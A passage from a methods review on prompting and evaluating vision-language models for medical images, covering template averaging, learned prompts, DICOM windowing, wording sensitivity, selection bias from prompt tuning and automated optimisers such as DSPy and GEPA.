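Researchers can average over several templates instead of picking one. *PhenoLIP* (2026) averages the vectors of twelve sentences for each label, such as "Evidence of [label]" and "A case of [label]". *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) instead averages the similarities, using 12 to 17 sentences for each way a finding can change between two X-rays. In the invented example, averaging the similarities gives 0.269 for pneumonia and 0.2665 for normal, which makes the probability of pneumonia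 about 56%. Averaging the vectors can give a slightly different result, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the averaged vector, and that length depends on how much a label's sentences differ.

Khlaut and colleagues found that scores levelled off after four or five templates. They also replaced the templates with real radiology reports, averaging the vectors of 50 reports from patients with a finding and 50 from patients without it. On one set of abdominal scans, Jolia scored higher than a model named Merlin with templates (78.0 to 77.7), but Merlin scored higher with reports (84.3 to 83.0).

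To repeat a template study, another team needs the averaging method, τ, the exact weights of both networks, and every sentence for every label, including those for "absent" or "normal".

### Learned prompts

Researchers can also tune a matching model's prompt on labelled images. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Lin, Xu and Qin, 2025) describes this as needing fewer resources than training the whole model further. Zhou and colleagues published an influential early method, CoOp (Context Optimization), in 2022. Software converts each token of a sentence into a vector before a text network processes it. CoOp keeps the label's name but replaces the template's words with vectors of numbers, which it adjusts step by step to raise the probability of the correct label on the training images. The model's weights stay fixed.

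The resulting vectors generally do not correspond to real words, so researchers cannot print the prompt in an appendix. They have to publish the vectors as a file, which works only with the text network they used.

The literature on learned prompts also uses "few-shot" differently. A 16-shot result means that researchers tuned the prompt on 16 images for each label, not that the prompt contains 16 examples.

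*BiomedXPro* (Silva, Eashwara and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to search for prompts that people can read. The LLM first writes 50 pairs of descriptions, each with one for the disease and one for its absence. A medical matching model uses each pair to classify the training images, and the software keeps the pairs that score above a threshold. It then shows the LLM ten of these pairs with their scores, asks for ten new ones, and repeats this for 500 rounds. Finally, the LLM groups pairs that describe the same feature, and the software keeps the best pair in each group. Each remaining pair votes on a new image, with a weight equal to its training score. One pair for melanoma contrasts "light brown or tan" pigment with "dark brown or black" pigment.

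On lymph node tissue from a hospital outside the training data, BiomedXPro reached an F1 of 90.2% with four training images per label, compared with 74.2% for CoOp. With 16 images, BiomedXPro scored 90.4% and CoOp 88.5%. On blood cells with 16 images, CoOp did better, at 75.5% against 72.2%. CoOp's score on the lymph node images fell from 78.8% with one training image per label to 70.8% with two. More data should not make a method worse, so these scores probably depend heavily on which images the researchers used, and anyone replicating the work needs to know which ones they chose.

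A readable prompt may still work for reasons unrelated to its meaning. One sentence the search selected for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, describes a cell with "an elongated or flattened shape". Neutrophils in a blood smear are usually round, yet the pair containing this sentence scored 0.74 on the training images.

With a method like BiomedXPro, the final sentences, their weights, the voting rule and the version of the matching model are enough to rerun the classifier. Repeating the search for those sentences also requires the LLM's name and version, its settings, the instructions it received and the training images. Silva and colleagues printed the instructions and the final sentence pairs in their appendix.

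### The image as part of the input

When a model writes answers, the text of its prompt may fit in one line, but the image has gone through several conversions. Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which hold the pixel values and a header with details of the scan. Researchers usually convert these files to ordinary formats such as PNG or JPEG. *MIRROR* (2026) describes this conversion. For a CT scan, software first converts the stored numbers to Hounsfield units (HU), a density scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000, and then selects the range of values to display, known as the window. Some files store brightness in reverse, and if the software ignores this, the model receives a negative of the image.

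DICOM pixels have 12 to 16 bits, according to *ABRA* (2026), so they can take thousands of values, while an ordinary greyscale image has 256. A window with centre C and width W spreads the values from C − W/2 to C + W/2 over those 256 levels, and values outside that range become black or white. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) used a lung window (centre −600 HU, width 1,500) and a mediastinal window for the soft tissue between the lungs (centre 40, width 400). Two tissues at 40 and 60 HU differ by about 13 grey levels in the mediastinal window and by about 3 in the lung window. A model that receives only the lung window has much less information for telling them apart, however the question is worded.

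Some models are trained on images converted in a particular way. Google's open-weight medical model MedGemma trained on CT images that combined three windows, one in each of the red, green and blue channels, after resizing to 896 × 896 pixels (*MedGemma Technical Report* (2025)). The next version changed the widest window (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026)). Plain greyscale slices therefore differ from the CT images that either version trained on.

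Researchers can repeat a test with another conversion to check whether their conclusion depends on the one they chose. *XGLASS* (2026) presents a method for choosing which CT slices to show a model. The main experiments used three windows, one in each colour channel, and a second test used one wide window copied into all three channels. With both conversions, choosing slices gave a higher F1 than showing the model every slice.

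A check on file conversion can leave out windowing, the step that matters. *Benchmarking Two Leading Large Language Models for Pulmonary Embolism Identification* converted CT slices to PNG files with 256 grey levels and found an error of exactly zero between sample slices before and after conversion. Windowing changes nearly every pixel value, so the slices had presumably been windowed before the comparison. In that case, the check shows that saving the files as PNG lost nothing, but it does not test the window.

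Conversion can also remove information about scale. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* gave GPT-5 head CT scans as JPEG images. The files did not include pixel spacing or slice thickness, so GPT-5 could not work out the absolute volume of the brain bleed from them.

Shrinking an X-ray from 2,500 to 896 pixels on each side removes fine detail, leaving about one-eighth as many pixels. Cropping can remove useful context, and a tight crop around a lesion reveals its location, as an arrow drawn on the image does.

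Poor image quality affects some models much more than others. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on questions about clean medical images, at 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 percentage points when the researchers degraded the images. GPT-4o mini and the medical models lost fewer than 8 points. Rankings based on clean images might not hold in a clinic that sends compressed or noisy files.

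A CT or MRI scan consists of many slices, and researchers have to decide how many to send, in what order and in how many requests. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* reports these choices in enough detail for another team to rebuild the input. The researchers took a slice every 5 mm from the middle 80% of each scan, up to 48 slices, and shrank each to at most 512 pixels on its longer side. They sent each slice in a separate request. For CT, each request showed the slice in two windows and told the model which windows they were. For yes-or-no questions about CT findings, the scan's score was the highest probability from any slice.

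When a single positive slice makes the whole scan positive, the number of slices affects the error rate. Suppose a model wrongly reports a finding on 1% of normal slices, independently. It would then wrongly flag about 21% of normal scans with 24 slices and 38% with 48. In practice, errors on neighbouring slices are not independent, so the increase would be smaller, but a paper that omits the number of slices still leaves out a factor that affects its false alarm rate.

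The order of the slices can also change a model's answer. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models whether brain tumours were high-grade or low-grade, then reversed the order of the MRI slices. GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 8% of cases with one type of MRI image and 14% with another. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer in 14% and 26% of cases, respectively. Swapping the order of the two labels in the prompt changed 3% to 12% of GPT-5.4's answers and 6% to 15% of Qwen's.

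### Question wording and answer lists

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested two small general-purpose models, LLaVA and Gemma, and their medical versions, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. For each of four diagnostic tasks, they used 50 images with the disease and 50 without. They asked about each image in six ways, with randomness turned off. On chest X-rays, MedGemma got 56% right when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 75% when the researchers swapped them. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it recognised all 50 normal X-rays both times, but found 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and 25 with the second.

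Accuracy can also hide a change in the answers. LLaVA-Med's accuracy was exactly 50% with all six wordings, but its F1 was 0 with the two lists of options and 67% with the other four questions. Because the 100 images were split evenly, these scores mean that it called every X-ray negative when given a list and every X-ray positive when asked one of the other questions.

The wording also affected how often models declined to answer. When McLaughlin and colleagues asked Gemma "Does this image contain pneumonia?", it gave no clear answer for 84 of the 100 X-rays. Its F1 was 93% when they excluded those cases and 15% when they counted them as errors. Adding "Answer in one word" to the questions raised MedGemma's average accuracy across the four tasks from 36% to 68%, mainly because refusals fell from 38% to 1%. A study therefore has to report both the number of refusals and how it scored them.

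A long list of options can lower accuracy. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave chat products 177 images of blood, urine and parasites, each with an arrow marking what to identify. When they asked an open question instead of offering 20 options, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 72.3% for ChatGPT-4o. The paper's 17% figure for Gemini's gain is the relative increase; the absolute increase is 11.3 percentage points.

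Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two tests. Yang and colleagues wrote the open question after seeing disappointing results from the list prompt, and tested it on the same images. In the open question, they also told the model that the image came from a laboratory proficiency test, and they scored the open answers by hand, allowing synonyms. They call only the open question "zero-shot", although the list prompt contained no solved examples either.

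Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, compared three prompts on 300 mouth lesions, with biopsy results as the reference standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-choice diagnosis was right in 49% of cases with a direct question, 55% when they told it to reason step by step without showing its reasoning, and 49% when they asked it to criticise and revise its first answer. Specialists were right in 61%. Step-by-step reasoning led to correct diagnoses for about 18 more patients than the direct question. The researchers sent each photograph inside a PDF with a short case history, so a team that sent the photograph and the text separately would be testing a different input.

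*Governance-Ready Small Language Models for Medical Imaging* (2025) compared prompts for identifying whether the beam in a chest X-ray had passed from front to back or from back to front. More elaborate prompts raised MiniCPM-V's accuracy from 54.1% to 59.2% but made little difference to Qwen2.5-VL, which had the highest accuracy at 62.7%.

Rewording a prompt does not fix every failure. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did worse on images of atypical anatomy than on images of typical anatomy. None of nine further prompts, including polite and terse rephrasings and a request to think step by step, closed the gap.

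### Clinical text sent with the image

When a prompt includes a patient's history or a radiology report, a model may get the correct answer from the text. *ModaLens* (2026) tested this by swapping each chest X-ray for one from another study, usually of the same patient, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. MedGemma 27B changed 1.4% of its answers when the prompt included the original report, compared with 10.3% when it did not. Putting the text before the image raised the 1.4% to 2.8%. A high score on prompts that contain the report is therefore weak evidence that the model can read the X-ray.

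Text about an image can change a model's predictions even when the image is missing. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) added an introduction about MRI to a prompt without supplying any MRI data, and on one dataset MedGemma 27B's F1 rose from 0.467 to 0.582. Researchers who compare a text-only prompt with one containing a scan and a sentence introducing it could therefore credit the scan with a gain that came from the sentence. They can check for this by also running the prompt with the sentence but without the scan.

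*Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) tested how models respond when the text contradicts the image. Avelar took 60 pairs of chest CT series from a lung cancer screening trial and removed slices from some of them, so the correct answer was known. Avelar then asked models whether both series in a pair covered the same part of the body, and gave them a one-line summary of the DICOM header that falsely described the pair as complete.

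The models accepted more defects when a false summary came in a second message, after they had given their own answer, than when it came in the same message as the image. Among defects each model had caught from the image alone, the share it accepted rose from 2% to 91% for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 43% to 100% for Nemotron-3.5-VL, and from 0% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures are for images that showed missing slices as black areas. A second message that only asked the models to confirm their decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so the change came from the false summary and not from the extra message. Haiku had caught 23 of 24 pairs with real mismatches. It accepted 5 of those 23 when the summary came with the image and 21 when it came afterwards.

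Some software shows a model a scan and only then looks up its header, so a study that sends both in one message may overestimate how well the model will do in that software. Adding a sentence that told the model to trust the image over the header cut reversals to 9% or less when the header came in a second message. Avelar recommends testing such a model with the image alone, with contradictory text in the same message, and with contradictory text after the model has answered, and reporting missed defects and false refusals separately for each test.

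## Choosing a prompt by hand

Researchers who tune a prompt by hand usually write a first version, run it on some cases, read the wrong answers, edit the wording and try again. They report the final version in the paper, usually without the earlier ones.

Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, did publish some of their earlier prompt wordings. They used GPT-4o to screen records for a systematic review of dopamine-related drugs for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that often accompanies depression. The model read each title and abstract and answered true or false to a list of criteria. The first instruction about diagnosis was "this study does not report participants with depression". A later version told the model when to return TRUE, and the final one added "(including chronic depression)". They added the names of two antidepressants,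 one misspelled, to the instruction about drugs. An intermediate version of the rule on study design omitted the word "NOT", which reversed the rule's meaning, and the final version restored it. The work took three months.

Other teams have tuned prompts on a similar scale. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a data scientist and six physicians spent six weeks on a prompt for summarising hospital stays. The physicians used it to summarise the stays of patients they had recently treated, everyone kept a journal of their experiments, and the team chose the version that performed best. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* describes 15 rounds of edits to a prompt for newborn intensive care. Information missing from the model's summaries guided each edit, and the researchers stopped when clinicians saw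 little further improvement.

Few studies describe how they tuned their prompts, so it is hard to say how many did. Zaghir and colleagues reviewed 45 medical papers on zero-shot or few-shot prompting. Five described tuning on large labelled datasets, 18 either did no tuning or reported every prompt they tried, and 22 gave results for one prompt without explaining how they had chosen it. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies from a search in October 2023, and 136 described no phase of testing or refining prompts. Newer reviews found papers that omit the prompt or the prompting strategy altogether. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, found no prompt in 64 of 246 radiology papers, and *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer* found no explicit prompting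 strategy in 12 of 28 studies. Reporting is somewhat better in software engineering, where 46.5% of papers mention refining their prompts and 44.06% report results for different wordings, according to *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026).

A paper that omits this history may report a misleading score. The score may understate what the model can do if the researchers used their first wording without testing it, and it is probably too high if they tuned the wording on the test cases.

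Calling a prompt "zero-shot" can also hide the tuning. Homiar and colleagues' final prompts contain no solved examples, so they fit the usual definition, but the team wrote them using human decisions on 1,045 records. Zaghir and colleagues recommend that authors avoid the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" for prompts tuned on labelled examples.

### Why the best score is too high

When researchers choose a prompt and score it on the same cases, its lead over the other prompts is partly due to chance. How much the lead is overstated depends on the number of prompts, the number of cases and how strongly the prompts' scores are correlated.

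Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 cases, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the highest would be about 87.5% on average, although no prompt is better than any other. The general formula is approximately:

expected best score = p + mₖ × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

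Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of cases and k is the number of prompts. mₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. With 20 independent scores, the last term is 1 and the expected best score is 80 + 1.87 × 4, about 87.5%.

The last term corrects for the correlation ρ between the prompts' scores. Some cases are hard for every prompt, and if the sample contains many of them, all 20 scores fall together. This shared variation makes up a fraction ρ of the variance in each score. The remaining fraction, 1 − ρ, separates the prompts' scores, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. With a correlation of 0.5, the best score is on average 80 + 1.87 × 4 × 0.71, or about 85.3%.

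A team can estimate the correlation from its own results. If d is the share of cases that exactly one of two prompts gets right, the last two terms of the formula multiply to √(d/(2n)). In the example, a correlation of 0.5 means that for any two prompts, exactly one is right on about 16 of the 100 cases.

The table shows by how many percentage points the best score would overstate a true accuracy of 80%, with a correlation of 0.5.

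| Prompts tried | 50 cases | 100 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Some prompts are better than others, and the one with the highest score is often among the better ones. Tuning can therefore improve a prompt and still produce a score that overstates its performance. The overstatement is smaller when one prompt is clearly ahead, because luck then has less influence on the choice.

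Hand tuning can also inflate a score in a way the formula doesn't account for. The formula assumes that the team wrote all its prompts without seeing the cases, but in hand tuning someone reads the errors and edits the prompt to fix them. An edit such as adding "including chronic depression" may help with many future records, or only with the few that prompted it.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) argues that a separate test set is necessary even when nobody has trained the model on the cases. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the researchers have still used the labels to choose among prompts.

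Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect with eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions. Software wrote the candidate prompts using one set of questions, and the researchers then scored a shortlist on another. The highest score on the second set was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a reference value that gave every shortlisted prompt nearly the same weight, depending on the subject and the software. Luck does not explain all of this gap, because a prompt that was truly better than average would also score above the reference value.

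In another comparison, which isolates the effect of luck better, the researchers chose the best prompt on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Choosing and scoring on the same questions gave averages 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, though a little of that difference comes from the split method having fewer questions to choose with. This small effect can matter when two prompts have close scores. On one maths test, the model GLM-4 scored 25.5% with its default prompt. The best tuned prompt scored 25.7% on the questions used to choose it but 24.8% with the split method, so tuning appeared to help only when the same questions were used for choosing and scoring.

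*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in published scores for embedding models, which turn text into vectors. For most models, the reported scores were above the median of those obtained with a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. It adds that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

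### Unequal effort

Many studies compare models, and the comparison is biased if the researchers put more work into the prompt for one of them. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the team tries 20 prompts on the first and one on the second, all on the same 100 cases. If the correlation between prompts is 0.5, the first model, scored with its best prompt, will appear to lead by about 5 points.

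A separate test set removes the part of this lead that comes from luck, but not the real gains from tuning the prompt for only one model. The same problem arises when researchers tune a prompt on one model and reuse it for the others, because its wording may suit the first model best.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) ranked five models on eight sets of general and business tasks, first with a shared prompt and then after software had tuned the prompt separately for each model. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, averaged 0.23 between the two rankings, so roughly four of the ten pairs switched places. On grade-school maths problems, the best model with the shared prompt was a large commercial one, and the best after tuning was an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters.

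The result varied by task. Tau was 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant into three categories, which the models already did well, and −0.40 for answering questions as a product consultant. Sadjoli and colleagues tuned only once per model and task, so some of the switches may be due to chance. They tested no reasoning models and no medical tasks. Their results are still a good reason to doubt a narrow lead in a clinical study that used one prompt for every model.

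A model's better result is more convincing when the prompts were tuned on the other model, because the bias then works against the better one. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* developed its prompts on Llama 3.2, a small model, and then used them with the much larger Llama 3.3, which still did better.

The comparator may also be a conventional program or a group of doctors. Of the 78 papers with hand-written prompts that Zaghir and colleagues reviewed, 48 (61%) compared the model only with other prompts, including all 13 papers from clinical journals. In the other 30, the prompted model did better than the comparator in 13, about the same in 4 and worse in 13. A paper that reports only how much its prompt improved therefore does not show whether an older method would have done better.

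Doctors can be at a disadvantage for a similar reason. After many rounds of editing, a prompt may contain the conventions behind the reference standard, such as whether asthma in childhood counts as "present". Doctors who receive only the question will lose points for not knowing these conventions. The comparison is fairer if doctors also get the written definitions and some practice cases.

### Remedies and their costs

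The most effective protection is a separate development set. In the example with 20 prompts, the team could choose the best-scoring prompt on one set of 100 cases and test it on another 100. The expected test score would then be 80%, the true accuracy. The main drawback is that someone has to label the extra cases. With a small development set, the team is more likely to choose a mediocre prompt, but the test score will still be a fair estimate of that prompt's accuracy.

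Homiar and colleagues did not know in advance how many records they would need to develop their prompts, so they drew them in stages, starting with 45 and then adding batches of 200 from a pool of nearly 13,000. They tested each wording on 50 records at a time and kept revising until the model found every relevant record or further edits stopped helping. This used 1,045 records. They then tested the final prompts on the other 11,939 and on two later updates of the review.

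During development, the team aimed to find 100% of relevant records. On the 11,939 records not used in development, the prompts found 91% of those that human screeners had thought worth reading in full. They found the only such record in the first update and 7 of 12 (58%) in the second, though the last figure is very uncertain because it rests on so few records. More importantly for this purpose, the prompts excluded no study that the reviewers included in the final review, although the two updates contained only three such studies.

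Setting cases aside for prompt development can be difficult in smaller studies. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* used 36 invented scenarios, ten of which the researchers had already tried on a DeepSeek model while developing the prompt and scoring rules. They kept those ten in the main analysis and repeated it with the other 26. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, dropping the ten cases raises the standard error from 6.7 to 7.8 percentage points. It also doesn't remove any advantage DeepSeek may have had because its answers showed the researchers which instructions and scoring rules to clarify.

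Another way to save cases is to choose a prompt on one half, score it on the other and repeat with different splits, as Zhang and colleagues did. This works if the team has written all the prompts in advance, but it does not work well for editing by hand, because the editor will remember errors from cases that are later used for scoring.

If researchers look at the test score, edit the prompt and test again on the same cases, the test set becomes a second development set. To prevent this, they can freeze the prompt, the scoring rules and any cut-offs before the test begins, and publish the date. In the colorectal cancer study, which used no cut-offs, the researchers froze the prompt and scoring rules before formal testing began on 8 September 2026. The drawback is that the team has to keep any mistake it finds afterwards. It can report a corrected version as an extra analysis, but needs new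 cases to measure that version's accuracy fairly.

Preregistration makes these decisions public before there are results. Before collecting any data, Özmen, Burisch and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in German Continuing Medical Education Assessments*, preregistered a test of whether four models can pass German doctors' training quizzes when the material comes in different PDF formats. The plan specifies 18 articles, four formats and three runs of each combination, for a total of 864 runs across the four models. It also specifies how to combine the runs. The main result is average accuracy, but a model passes a quiz if at least one of its three runs reaches the pass mark. This best-of-three rule would overstate a model's usual performance, but the researchers want to know whether someone could use a model to cheat.

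Preregistration restricts the choice of prompt only if it includes the wording. Özmen and colleagues promise to publish their exact templates and to keep the main parts the same for all four models, but their protocol only outlines the prompt. They acknowledge that keeping the main parts the same reduces differences due to prompting but does not show that the prompt works equally well for every model.

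A log of every wording and its score takes little effort to keep, and journals like those of the hospital summary team would be enough. Readers can use the log to see how many prompts the team tried and to estimate, with the formula above, how much the best score may be inflated. The log should include abandoned prompts, because they add to the inflation even if the paper doesn't mention them.

Equal tuning budgets take the most work. The researchers set a limit, such as ten wordings, two days of work or 100 development cases, and apply it to every model and comparator. With five models, this takes five times as much work as tuning one prompt. Separate tuning shows which model does best after a given amount of work, rather than with one shared wording. A hospital that plans to tune a prompt for whichever model it buys needs to know this. If the researchers cannot do that much work, they can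 at least write the shared prompt without testing it on any of the models, so that none has an advantage.

### A fixed tool and a clinician's own words

One argument for hand tuning is that doctors also reword a question when they get a vague or odd answer. A score from the first attempt may therefore understate how well the model performs in practice.

A score from prompts tuned on the test cases does not show what doctors would achieve by rewording their questions. A researcher who tunes a prompt on labelled cases can see which wording gave more correct answers, but a doctor with a new patient has no correct diagnosis to check against and can reword the question only when the answer looks wrong. Sometimes a correct answer will look wrong, and rewording will replace it with an error.

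A study of clinicians' own wording should let them reword their prompts, but some studies test a tool with a fixed prompt. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* evaluated a summary tool built into a Dutch hospital's record system. The vendor had chosen the model, GPT-4o, and the researchers could not change it. Tuning the prompt by hand is a normal part of developing such a tool.

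When clinicians write their own questions, the study has to sample clinicians as well as patients. Each participant handles new cases, rewords their questions as often as they like and commits to a final answer, which the researchers score. Adding cases cannot make up for having few participants. If clinicians' true accuracies with the model have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, this variation alone gives the average of ten clinicians a standard error of 2.5 points (8/√10), however many cases each one handles. With 40 clinicians, it falls to 1.3 points.

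*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested three prompts on ten models, using 45 descriptions of symptoms and repeating each combination ten times. One prompt was ordinary, and the other two followed strategies that people use to make decisions. Giving every model the same prompts made the comparison between models fairer than if a prompt had been tuned for one of them. The results show how well the prompts work when software applies them every time. But no patients took part, so the study does not replace testing with users, who might leave out an important symptom when worried or not follow the advice.

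## Choosing a prompt by algorithm

Automated prompt optimisation uses software to write, test and edit prompts instead of having researchers do this by hand. The researchers supply labelled cases and a scoring rule, and the software generates candidate prompts, scores them and returns the best one. The model's weights stay the same, and the result is normally readable text, unlike the vectors that CoOp learns for matching models. Several medical studies use DSPy, an open-source library introduced in *DSPy* (2023).

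### Inputs, loop and output

Suppose a hospital wants to tune the asthma prompt and has 300 discharge summaries that doctors have labelled "present" or "absent". An optimiser needs:

- a task program, which is the code that inserts each summary into the prompt, sends it to the model and reads the answer
- a starting prompt, such as the zero-shot asthma prompt
- labelled cases, usually split into a training set and a validation set, with a separate test set that the optimiser never receives
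- a metric, which is a rule that gives each answer a score
- a proposer, which is the language model that writes new instructions and may be stronger than the model under test
- a budget, which limits the number of rounds or requests.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe a general loop:

1. The proposer writes a candidate prompt, or the software assembles one from existing parts.
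2. The task program runs the candidate on a batch of cases, say 25 summaries.
3. The metric scores the answers, and their average is the candidate's score.
4. The optimiser records the score and uses it to decide what to try next.
5. When the budget runs out, the optimiser returns the candidate with the best score.

DSPy saves the result as a plain-text file containing the final instructions and any solved examples. According to its documentation, a typical run costs about two US dollars and takes ten minutes, though some runs cost tens of dollars. The documentation suggests different optimisers for about 10, at least 50 and at least 200 cases.

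The metric matters because the search selects the prompt that scores highest on it, even if that prompt is useless in practice. If only 30 of the 300 summaries record asthma, a prompt that always makes the model answer "absent" is 90% accurate but finds none of the patients with asthma. A hospital can avoid this by using F1 or by penalising missed cases more than false alarms. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) recommends a metric that combines such penalties with checks on the output format. It recommends using this metric only for the search, and reporting ordinary measures such as precision and recall on cases held back from the search.

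### Four optimisers

BootstrapFewShot with random search changes only the examples in a prompt. It runs the task program on training cases and keeps those where the model's answer passes the metric, together with any reasoning the model wrote. It then builds several random sets of these examples, scores a prompt with each set, and returns the best prompt. In the documentation's sample code, each prompt holds up to four examples made this way plus up to four taken directly from the labelled data, and the search tries ten random sets. The metric usually checks only the final answer, so a case that the model answered correctly through faulty reasoning can become an example.

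On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% with examples that *DSPy* generated this way and 72.4% with examples that included human-written reasoning. On the development set, it had scored 80.3% and 78.6% respectively. Most of the drop with the generated examples probably occurred because the development questions were easier, since the score with human-written reasoning also fell, although no search had selected those examples.

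MIPROv2 tunes instructions and examples together. It first collects examples as above. Next, a proposer uses the program's code, the data and some of the successful answers to write a set of possible instructions. The optimiser then tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches and fits a statistical model to predict which untested combinations will score well. Ten instructions and ten example sets make 100 combinations, and the predictions let the search concentrate on promising ones.

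Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the first version, MIPRO, with Llama 3 8B and averaged five runs per task. One task was to predict heart disease from 13 patient features. The starting prompt scored 26.8%. Tuning only the instructions gave 25.8%, tuning only the examples gave 79.2%, and tuning both gave 74.2%. They attribute the failure of instruction tuning to a starting prompt that gave no criteria for heart disease. Random guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task, so the low scores probably also had a systematic cause, such as answers in a form that the metric did not accept.

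The starting prompt can limit the result even after tuning. In a flower classification task, the starting prompt accidentally contained a misspelled species name. MIPRO raised the score from 32% to 68.7% with that prompt, but reached 88.6% when it started from the correct spelling.

SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent), whose source code is in DSPy's documentation, concentrates on cases that the model gets right only some of the time. By default, each round draws 32 training cases and runs each six times with prompts from a growing pool. For the cases whose scores vary most, SIMBA either adds a successful answer as an example in a prompt or asks a model to write a rule from the attempts. After eight rounds, it scores up to seven prompts on the whole training set and returns the best. With 500 training cases and a one-step task, a run takes up to about 6,800 requests, not counting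 those that write the rules. The final score tends to overstate accuracy on new cases because it comes from the same cases used to create the rules and examples.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises instructions using written feedback. It divides the training data into a feedback set and a validation set. In each round, GEPA runs one prompt on a few feedback cases. A second model, the reflection model, receives the prompt, the answers, their scores and a comment on each answer. In the asthma task, a comment might read "The correct answer was absent, because the patient last needed treatment at age nine". The reflection model then writes a revised prompt. If this prompt does better on the same cases, GEPA scores it on the validation set and adds it to the pool of candidate prompts.

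Always revising the top-scoring prompt can leave the search stuck on one approach. GEPA therefore also keeps prompts that score best on at least one validation case, and more often revises those that score best on many. In a comparison on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the top-scoring prompt.

Across six general tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, and MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's because they contained instructions rather than several solved examples.

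### Ten image-reading models on five tasks

In *Prompt Triage*, Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues (2025) ran all four optimisers on ten open-weight VLMs with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The five tasks covered radiology questions, endoscopy images, chest X-rays, skin tone and skin diagnosis. The comparison prompts were handwritten prompts from an earlier study, with a request to reason step by step. For each combination of model, task and optimiser, the researchers drew 500 training cases at random, tuned the prompt and scored it on a separate test set. They did this three times with different training cases and averaged the results.

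Their main result is a median relative improvement of 53% over the handwritten prompts. The table gives the average across the ten models for the handwritten prompts and for SIMBA, the optimiser that most often came first. It also gives the number of models for which the handwritten prompt beat all four optimisers.

| Task (dataset) | Test cases | Measure | Handwritten | SIMBA | Handwritten wins |
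|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology questions (VQA-RAD) | 451 | near-exact match | 41.8 | 46.9 | 1 |
| Endoscopy images (GastroVision) | 1,586 | F1 | 16.8 | 24.3 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 265 | F1 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 2 |
| Skin tone (DDI) | 104 | exact match | 31.3 | 73.5 | 0 |
| Skin diagnosis (DDI) | 104 | correct diagnosis in top three | 12.9 | 27.4 | 0 |

These averages were calculated from the paper's scores for the individual models. The paper's own row of averages does not match those scores. For example, it gives 56.5 for SIMBA on skin tone.

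The 53% figure can be reproduced from the individual scores as the median relative gain over 49 of the 50 combinations of model and task, leaving out one where the handwritten prompt scored zero. However, it uses whichever of the four optimisers did best on the test set in each combination, which a team could not know in advance. The median gain is 46% if SIMBA is always used and 35% if GEPA is always used. Relative gains also look large when the starting score is low. In absolute terms, the median gain from the best optimiser is about 12 points.

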